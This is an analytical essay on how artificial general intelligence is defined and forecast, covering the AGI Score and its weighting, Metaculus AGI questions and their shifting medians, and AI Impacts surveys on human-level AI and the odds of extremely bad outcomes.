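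The length of the shortest program also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language it is written in. Legg and Hutter admit that a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expect this to matter little for very capable agents if the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice can reverse the ranking. They construct a weighting that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from some chosen behaviour. An agent that does nothing can then score close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to define a natural one.

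The choice of reference machine looks like a convention. People may argue about which machine is more natural, but they won't accuse each other of disregarding anyone's interests. The formula also isn't much use to forecasters, because no program can compute $K$ exactly, so a forecasting question could only resolve on an approximation.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

A more practical approach is to give machines the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Halperin used this standard in denying that AGI had arrived.

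The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that shaped most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests, such as memory tests, on which the same people tend to do well. The tests in such a group probably draw on a shared ability. The theory has more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning above them, and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score".

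| Domain | Example of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | understanding a document, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, planning, guessing others' beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | repeating and rearranging a list | 2% | 4% |
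| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | describing pictures, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

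Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, relied on the published figures. There seems to be no official score for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can grade a model, since the definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but different graders may reach different totals, so a forecaster would need to know who was going to do the grading.

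Graders could disagree about memory in particular. A model can make up for poor long-term memory by searching through saved notes or by processing a very long text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't regard them as a substitute for memory. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can resume a project from last week may accept saved notes as good enough, and would then expect AGI sooner.

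The "well-educated adult" is also less ordinary than the phrase suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so even a lawyer would fall short if they had forgotten calculus.

General knowledge covers anything "important enough" that most well-educated people have come across it, so somebody has to judge what is important. The sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna, the US civil rights movement and the use of contrapposto in Greek and Roman sculpture. US history and European history each have a heading, and the rest of the world shares one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

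They also leave out six physical or sensory domains, including smell, touch and movement, that appear in one standard list of the theory's broad abilities. They say they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. If the six counted equally with the other ten, a machine with no body that was perfect in the ten would score 10/16, or 63%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same theory, gives half of its score for generality to a single sensory and motor domain, so a machine that scored zero in that domain couldn't score above 50% overall.

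### Averages and bottlenecks

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth" and say other weights could be reasonable. To see how much the weights matter, suppose a system is perfect in eight domains and scores zero in vision and long-term memory storage.

| Rule for combining the domains | Score |
|---|---|
| Vision and memory count half as much as the others | 8/9 = 89% |
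| All domains count equally | 8/10 = 80% |
| Vision and memory count double | 8/12 = 67% |
| The weakest domain decides | 0% |

Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master vision in 2028 and memory in 2032, and has to say when a system will first score at least 85%. If vision and memory count half as much as the other domains, a system has already reached that score. With equal weights, it happens in 2028, when the score rises to 90%. If the two domains count double, mastering vision raises the score only to 10/12, or 83%, so the forecast is 2032. The forecast is also 2032 if the overall score is the score in the weakest domain.

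But the choice among these rules doesn't affect when a system first scores 100%, because they all require a perfect score in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%. Under their definition, the weights affect how close to AGI a machine appears to be, while the date of arrival depends on which domains are included and the performance required for full marks in each. Counting mathematics double therefore wouldn't change the forecast date, but leaving out touch and movement could bring it forward by years.

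An average can still mislead people about progress. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the simple average with a family of averages that punish weak spots. If $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and there are $n$ domains, the generalised mean is

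$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity only the weakest domain counts. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 27% and 58% on the simple average. (Fourati used an earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5 had one more point.)

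Fourati's argument for this is mostly factual. Reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a machine can't really make up for weakness in one ability with strength in another. But the new measure involves arbitrary choices too. At $p = 0$ it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Replacing them with a thousandth would have given about 31%.

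The choice of average also affects how much a given advance raises the score. Fourati simulates a model like GPT-5 whose score for memory storage rises from 0 to 30%. This adds only 3 points to the simple average but raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Two people who expect the same breakthrough in memory could therefore disagree widely about how near AGI is if they extrapolate from different averages.

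### Is intelligence a thick concept?

*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that these disagreements are not only about measurement, because intelligence is itself a thick concept. When we call behaviour intelligent, we partly mean that it is desirable, so anyone who writes a definition or a test has to decide which behaviour is desirable. One example is how definitions treat physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. Other definitions ignore such tasks, and *Unsocial Intelligence* regards ranking the mental above the physical as a value judgement.

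Testing only mental abilities may reflect a value judgement, but it doesn't have to. Someone can study eyesight without implying that hearing is worthless, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring only the mind. It becomes a value judgement when somebody presents a high score as the point at which machines catch up with human beings. A nurse or a carpenter could reasonably object, because their work also takes physical skill.

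Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* traces how people have long used claims about intelligence to justify putting some groups above others, through patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism. Cave thinks this legacy still affects debates about AI, partly because people who equate intelligence with dominance are quicker to fear superintelligence. The history suggests that readers will take a forecast of "human-level intelligence" to mean more than the tests can support, though it doesn't show that a score on a memory test contains a value judgement.

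Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, accuse some researchers of "presuming value-neutrality", which means presenting a goal as purely technical or scientific when it involves political, social or ethical considerations. They give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. This is only partly fair, because Legg and Hutter knew that values influence intelligence tests and designed their formula in response. But they called the result objective, and someone could object on ethical grounds that it scores agents without regard to what their goals are.

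### Conventional weights and the *g* factor

One reply is that the weights in a score are conventions. This works for the choice between 10% and 9%, but not for everything on the list. It depends on why people would choose differently. Someone who wants memory to count double because a forgetful machine makes a poor assistant is interested in a slightly different question, and we can calculate both scores. But the objection that giving European and US history their own headings treats everyone else's past as less important is a value judgement that no statistic will settle.

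Some tasks even require the grader to make a value judgement. One item in the memory-retrieval domain tests how quickly the machine can think of alternative solutions by asking for ways to get a reluctant child to go to school. The grader has to decide whether "threaten to lock her out of the house" counts as a solution. Other tests leave out such judgements, so a machine that understands other people's beliefs perfectly can get full marks for theory of mind even if it would use that understanding to defraud them.

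Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, accept that intelligence is a thick concept and that their own label, "True Intelligence", is evaluative, but maintain that the conditions they list under it are not. Whether a machine can revise its knowledge without retraining depends on how it works, not on whether we approve. That seems right, so nobody needs to make a value judgement to apply those conditions when a forecast is resolved. Values could still have influenced the choice of measure. Their first condition, for instance, is that the machine should combine its senses through some form of body, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't require.

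A stronger defence appeals to *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* summarises this pattern in a single number. A statistician can calculate it without judging whether a high *g* is good. The psychologists Warne and Burningham, whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise, favour a purely statistical definition because cultures disagree about what intelligence is.

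Critics object that correlations among tests don't prove that a single underlying ability causes them. This is a problem for the claim that *g* explains anything, but *Unsocial Intelligence* grants that *g* could serve as shorthand for the correlations. Somebody also has to choose the tests, though the choice matters less if they all correlate strongly. *g* therefore doesn't seem to contain a value judgement when it is used only to describe a pattern in human test scores.

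The defence doesn't carry over to the AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't derive their equal weights from correlations, and the correlations come from people anyway. Machines don't follow the same pattern, as GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. Researchers could calculate a new factor from the results of many AI systems, but it would only rank them, without showing where general intelligence begins. Somebody has to choose that threshold, whether it is the average adult, the well-educated adult or the best human in each field. A forecast of a model's score on a fixed statistical factor in 2030 could be neutral, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive also needs a threshold.

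### A comparison of five kinds of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes one example from each of five families of AGI definitions and rates it on five criteria. A definition is "testable" if competent people could agree on the result, and "broad" if it demands ability across very different domains. The other three criteria are whether it names the standard to beat, gives results that stay comparable over time, and makes clear if the machine must set its own goals.

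| Family of definitions | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Replacing human labour (OpenAI's Charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of ability (Google DeepMind) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Tests of mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
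| Learning new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

A sixth position holds that no shared definition is possible or desirable. It rates low on testability, and the other criteria don't apply.

The same work considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports this claim only under the family of definitions based on beating people at chosen tasks. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires parity in every domain, so the claim fails under that definition. Two people could therefore use the same phrase and look at the same results but disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

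One person assigned all of the ratings, and nobody has yet checked whether others would assign the same ones. The "high" rating for testability means only that graders can follow a common procedure. A memory test that works for people may still measure something else in a machine.

The ratings are also specific to one purpose, letting the public settle whether AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that forecasters would instead want a definition that follows measurable trends. A definition with a poor rating could still be easier to forecast.

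## AGI as a checklist: the Metaculus questions

Forecasters can also define AGI by listing tests that a machine must pass, without relying on a theory of intelligence. Metaculus has two long-running questions of this kind. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), whose author is listed only by first name, sets the easier tests and opened in January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) sets harder ones and opened that August. About 1,800 people have made forecasts on the first question and 1,900 on the second.

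### The two lists

A "weakly general" AI system has to pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily pass:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the machine has to say what is too big.
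- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One unified system must do all this, so four specialist programs bundled together would not qualify. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe what is happening in the game.

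The harder question drops the college-educated human and requires only that "at least some humans" can pass each test. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, part of an online reference work on AI, preserves a copy of the criteria from March 2026. A single system must again pass all four:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the human participants.
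- Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it satisfactorily assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

### Which tests need a judge

A computer could mark the programming test by running each solution against the benchmark's test cases. A person could mark MMLU, the Winograd schemas and the SAT from an answer key, and could count rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Other parts of the criteria need judgement.

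| Wording | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| "reliably" passes a Turing test | how many judges the machine must fool, and how often |
| a "robust" set of Winograd schemas | which sentences a machine can't get right by a trick |
| a "unified" system | how loosely the parts may be connected |
| a "well-designed" two-hour test | whether Metaculus's administrators accept the judges and the set-up |
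| "satisfactorily" assembled | how many crooked parts a model car may have |
| a "sufficiently similar" demonstration | whether another test or another kit can stand in |

Most of this discretion looks technical. People who disagree about whether AGI would be a good thing can still agree that a robot has failed to assemble a model car if the wheels fall off. In a borderline case, they would probably argue about whether the robot had shown that it can follow instructions with its hands, which is the purpose of the test.

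More detailed rules can also replace much of the discretion. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires judges and human participants who are experts in how AI systems fail. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. Administrators still have to decide whether a test was well designed and exclude cheating, but none of the added rules depends on anyone's morals. An administrator might demand a stricter test because a false announcement of AGI could alarm the public. That would be a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, about how much evidence is enough, and it would not change the definition.

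Values have more influence on the decision to use a Turing test at all. To pass, a machine has to persuade people that it is human. According to Metaculus background text quoted on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, an AI would need "a high level of skill at deception" to pass a high-quality test. A Manifold trader objects that companies design the leading models not to pass as human. A developer that thinks lying to users is wrong, and so trains its model always to admit to being an AI, makes the model less general by this standard. A forecaster who regards honesty as part of intelligence would want nearly the opposite test.

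Even an answer key can contain moral judgements. One of MMLU's subjects gives pairs of short stories and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong. But it specifies "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020", so a machine or a person who rejects those standards can still answer correctly. (One subject in 57 is also worth less than two points of the average.)

### How the forecasts moved

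In early 2020 the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The table gives later medians from copies of the Metaculus pages and, for March 2026, from Longterm Wiki.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
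| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median for the easier question slipped by almost 14 months between July 2025 and June 2026. This looks like growing scepticism, but waiting alone could have caused it. In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of weakly general AI at 25% by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. Suppose that by the end of December they had learned only that it hadn't happened yet. If $F(t)$ is the old probability of arrival by date $t$, and $s$ is the end of December, the new probability is

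$$F_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}.$$

With $F(s)$ at 25%, the new median is the date at which the old probability was 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, so it falls in November 2028 if the forecasters spread their probability evenly between those dates. They probably put more of it on the earlier dates, which would make the new median somewhat earlier, but another half-year of waiting would push it later again. The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028, so forecasters hadn't necessarily become more pessimistic about AI.

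The passage of time explains less of the change in the harder question. In February 2025, forecasters gave only a 25% chance to a date before October 2026, yet by October 2025 their median had moved more than three years later. They seem to have changed their minds about at least one of the tests.

AI capabilities were meanwhile growing faster than most people had predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd scored other forecasts, so the two findings don't conflict. But anyone who used the Metaculus medians to gauge progress could have concluded in June 2026 that AI was slowing down.

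Both medians then moved earlier. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the harder question, they gave a median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. Neither question had resolved by then.

### Held up by an Atari game

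Some people think the easier question should already have resolved or be close to it. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of its four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only Montezuma's Revenge.

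Not everyone expected this test to come last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only adversarial one.

If a list requires every test, the date depends on the last test passed. Requiring only three of the four tests would have dated weakly general AI to GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, provided that GPT-4.5 could also do what Mollick credited to its predecessors. The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage uses a similarly lenient rule. Under the terms Marcus gives in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of their ten tasks by then, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Failing one task wouldn't be enough to decide the bet, though a panel of judges still has to rule on the tasks.

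A test can also go unpassed for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The question about weakly general AI doesn't depend on the Loebner contest, because it accepts any test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody still has to organise one. The limit of ten SAT exams could also cause trouble, because the training data of a model trained on much of the public internet probably includes more than ten, and only the developer could check.

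AI systems have already done things that seem much harder than exploring 24 rooms in an Atari game, so it is hard to see why an employer, a regulator or a worried parent should wait for that result. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on 21 September 2026. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, using software it had written to play the game. The same model completed the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

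The delay also affects other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast in the second half of 2026 was 28. If nobody runs the Atari test for a year, that gap shrinks by a year, even if superintelligence arrives on the same date.

The Atari test still has some value, because it is the only one of the four that directly requires a machine to learn a new skill from limited practice, which is close to what Joscha Bach thinks current systems lack. NetHack isn't a substitute, because Astra played it through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code. The requirement that a single system pass all four tests matters for a similar reason. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57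 appeared. But GPT-3 couldn't play Atari games and Agent57 couldn't hold a conversation, so calling the question "resolved in spirit" means dropping the part of the definition that was about generality.

### Passing the tests without being general

A list can also be too easy, and the Winograd schemas are the clearest case. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) praises the challenge because everyone can tell when a machine has solved it. But researchers had wrongly assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models passed the test without showing that they could reason about everyday situations, so their scores, though accurate, measured something narrower than people had hoped.

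The same may happen with the harder Metaculus question. Longterm Wiki warns that a system could pass all of the question's tests and still be unable to replace human workers. On Manifold, people can bet on *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The market's creator will look at whichever AI resolves the Metaculus question and decide whether they feel comfortable calling it AGI. At one point traders put the chance that the creator would not feel comfortable at 76%. The market is small, and resolving it requires the kind of judgement that the Metaculus list was meant to avoid.

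The gap is easy to miss because few people who quote a median forecast also quote the tests. The Decoder's headline writers presented a forecast of when AI would pass tests on pronouns, school mathematics, chat and an Atari game as a prediction of "human-like AI".

### What a fixed list makes possible

Without a list of conditions, though, it can be impossible to tell whether a forecast was right. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich made nine predictions in his annual State of AI Report, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich is unusually willing to grade his own predictions. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But he can't grade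 "AGI 2027" this way, because it states no conditions. The September 2026 announcements that AGI had arrived didn't state any either.

The usual alternative is to let experts decide. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve yes only if industry experts agreed that it had happened. One trader refused to bet because industry experts "are biased", and asked for a testable definition. An expert who works for an AI company may have shares in it, and another may have spent a career predicting that the approach would fail. Such biases have little effect on a test like whether a program has explored 24 rooms.

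A published list also makes it harder to change the standard without anyone noticing. The web address of the easier Metaculus question still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system", and early copies of its criteria define "an artificial general intelligence" by the same four tests the question uses now. Metaculus changed the name to the more modest "weakly general AI" as machines got closer to passing, and anyone can compare the two versions.

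## Human-level AI and "extremely bad" outcomes in the AI Impacts surveys

A definition of human-level AI that requires machines to beat people at everything doesn't need a list of tests or weights for different kinds of work. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers about two such definitions since 2016. It also asks them how good or bad the result would be for humanity.

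In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. It offered them $50 each and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. This was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in October 2025.

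That month Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon". They don't seem to have appeared yet, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Other teams have run surveys since. One at University College London questioned over 4,000 researchers, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, though Grace puts its response rate at 4%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This result can't be compared closely with the 2023 survey, in which 35% said slower progress would make them most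 optimistic about humanity's future, because the two questions are too different.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), achieved when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether anyone would use the machines.

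| Survey | HLMI: 10% chance by | HLMI: 50% chance by | FAOL: 10% chance by | FAOL: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2023 the two forecasts reached 50% in years 69 years apart, although the events seem nearly the same. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation then can't come later than HLMI, so for every date $t$

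$$P(\text{FAOL by } t) \ge P(\text{HLMI by } t).$$

The survey found the opposite. Different people answered the two questions (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and two random groups of that size are very unlikely to differ so much by chance in what they expected from AI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, they consider the gap a framing effect, in which how a question is asked changes the answer. They also point to differences in what respondents read beforehand, including that only those given the HLMI question were asked to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That assumption could explain the whole gap only if respondents otherwise thought wars or other disasters were likely to hold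 AI back for decades.

The other difference is the order of the questions. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. Full automation requires automating even the last occupation, just as the Metaculus question requires passing even the last test. Thinking about a very hard job first could therefore easily lead respondents to give a later date for full automation.

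The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) mentions two more possibilities. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also take full automation to require that employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this second mistake when it says that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

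Wording can change these forecasts a lot even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents a probability and asked for the number of years, and gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years, and the second group's put it at 34.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL shows that the answers are sensitive to wording, but it doesn't by itself show a difference in values. Random assignment should have given both groups much the same mix of values, so values could have caused the gap only if the two wordings brought different ones to mind. The survey didn't test this, but it is possible, since "teaching fractions" sounds like a result that someone wants, while "teacher" sounds like a person.

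The forecast dates are now mostly of historical interest. Respondents in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced an AI proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Later panels have also been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute wrote up the answers.

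### A nurse, a judge and a priest

Both definitions also exclude aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Without this exclusion, a law that reserved jury service for humans could postpone HLMI forever, however capable machines became.

But to apply the instruction, we need a view about what the work is for. Sometimes being human helps a worker get a result that a machine might get by other means. In other cases, having a human do the work is part of what the work provides. The word "intrinsically" seems to cover only the second kind of case, and people disagree about which work falls under it.

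Part of a nurse's job is sitting with frightened patients. If the purpose is to calm them, a machine can compete, and we could find out who does it better by asking patients how they felt. Someone else may think that a frightened patient needs the company of a person who could also fall ill and die. On that view, no machine can do this part of the job, and survey respondents are told to ignore it.

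The person who thinks human company is essential has to leave it out of the forecast, so they count nursing as automatable once machines can handle the dressings and doses. The person who thinks of comfort as a skill counts it as automatable only when machines are also good at comforting people. Oddly, if both have the same expectations about technology, the one who attaches more importance to the human part of nursing should give the earlier date.

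Similarly, if a judge's work is to apply the law correctly and consistently, being human is no advantage, and a machine that makes fewer mistakes is a better judge. But if judging is also a way for a community to hold its own members to account, the judge has to be one of them. Deciding cases is then excluded from the comparison, and only legal research and drafting remain. The jury example doesn't help much here. The law determines whom a court accepts as a juror, and a parliament could change the law, so the advantage doesn't seem intrinsic.

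Catholics believe that only an ordained man can say Mass, so for them a machine that spoke every word perfectly would not have said it. A sociologist may think that a priest's work is to console people and hold a parish together, and could check whether a machine did that. A Catholic who follows the survey's instruction has to estimate when sermons, accounts and visits to the sick will be automated, and may reasonably feel that these tasks alone aren't the priesthood. The definition leaves unclear whether an occupation with no tasks left on which to compare humans and machines counts as automated or should be excluded.

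Suppose that these are the last three occupations to go, and that everyone expects the following (the dates are invented):

| Occupation | Machines beat people at the uncontested work | Machines also beat people at the contested work |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2034 (dressings and doses) | 2045 (calming patients) |
| Judge | 2030 (research and drafting) | 2040 (deciding cases) |
| Priest | 2031 (sermons and accounts) | 2055 (consoling the bereaved) |

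A respondent who thinks that being human is intrinsic to all the contested work should set that work aside and date full automation to 2034, while one who thinks it is intrinsic to none of the work should count all of it and answer 2055. Another might overlook the instruction to set such work aside, or refuse to follow it, and answer "never".

AI Impacts kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years. Its overall forecast averages everyone's probabilities, so people who say "never" lower it at every date. If a quarter of respondents said "never", the overall average would reach 50% only when the others averaged about 67%.

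Deciding whether full automation has arrived requires a value judgement about what nurses, judges and priests are for, because the definition covers all occupations. HLMI requires the same kind of judgement, because the tasks it covers include comforting a patient. The definition in OpenAI's Charter can be met even if a few jobs are disputed, because it only requires machines to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work.

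There is little sign that respondents were thinking about any of this. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computing or mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). AI Impacts sorted the answers using the US government's classification, which includes nurses among healthcare practitioners but puts judges and clergy in categories outside the top five. Some respondents may have set aside the human part of such jobs, as instructed, while others may just have thought of their own job.

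### From "extremely good" to "extremely bad"

AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to say how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity will be "in the long run". They had to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). (The medians don't add up to 100%, because each one may come from a different respondent.)

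| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (example: human flourishing grows rapidly) | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (example: human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

The survey gives examples only for the two extreme outcomes. Respondents had to decide where to put, say, a future in which AI cures most diseases and a few families own nearly everything. To judge whether an outcome was good or bad "on balance", they also had to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but those respondents may have drawn the line between good and bad in different places.

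That makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose that every respondent gives a 3% chance to extinction and a 12% chance to a permanent surveillance state. Half of them call the surveillance state "extremely bad" and answer 15%. The other half call it "on balance bad" and answer 3%. The mean is 9%, as in the real survey, but nobody thinks that any of these events has a 9% chance of happening. In general, if everyone has the same beliefs, the mean is

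$$\bar{P} = \sum_k p_k \, a_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of future $k$ and $a_k$ is the share of respondents who would call that future extremely bad. Here it is 3% × 1 + 12% × 0.5 = 9%.

Suppose instead that everyone reserves "extremely bad" for extinction, but half give extinction a 3% chance and half give it 15%. The survey would record the same answers, although the first group disagrees about values and this one about facts. In the group that disagrees about values, the median would also depend on how people interpret "extremely bad". It would be 3% if slightly more than half took the narrow view, and 15% if slightly more than half took the broad view.

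Changes over time are probably easier to interpret than the level in any one year. The mean for "extremely bad" was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, with the same wording. Researchers' ideas about what would be extremely bad probably didn't change much in fourteen months, so the drop more likely reflects a change in what they expected.

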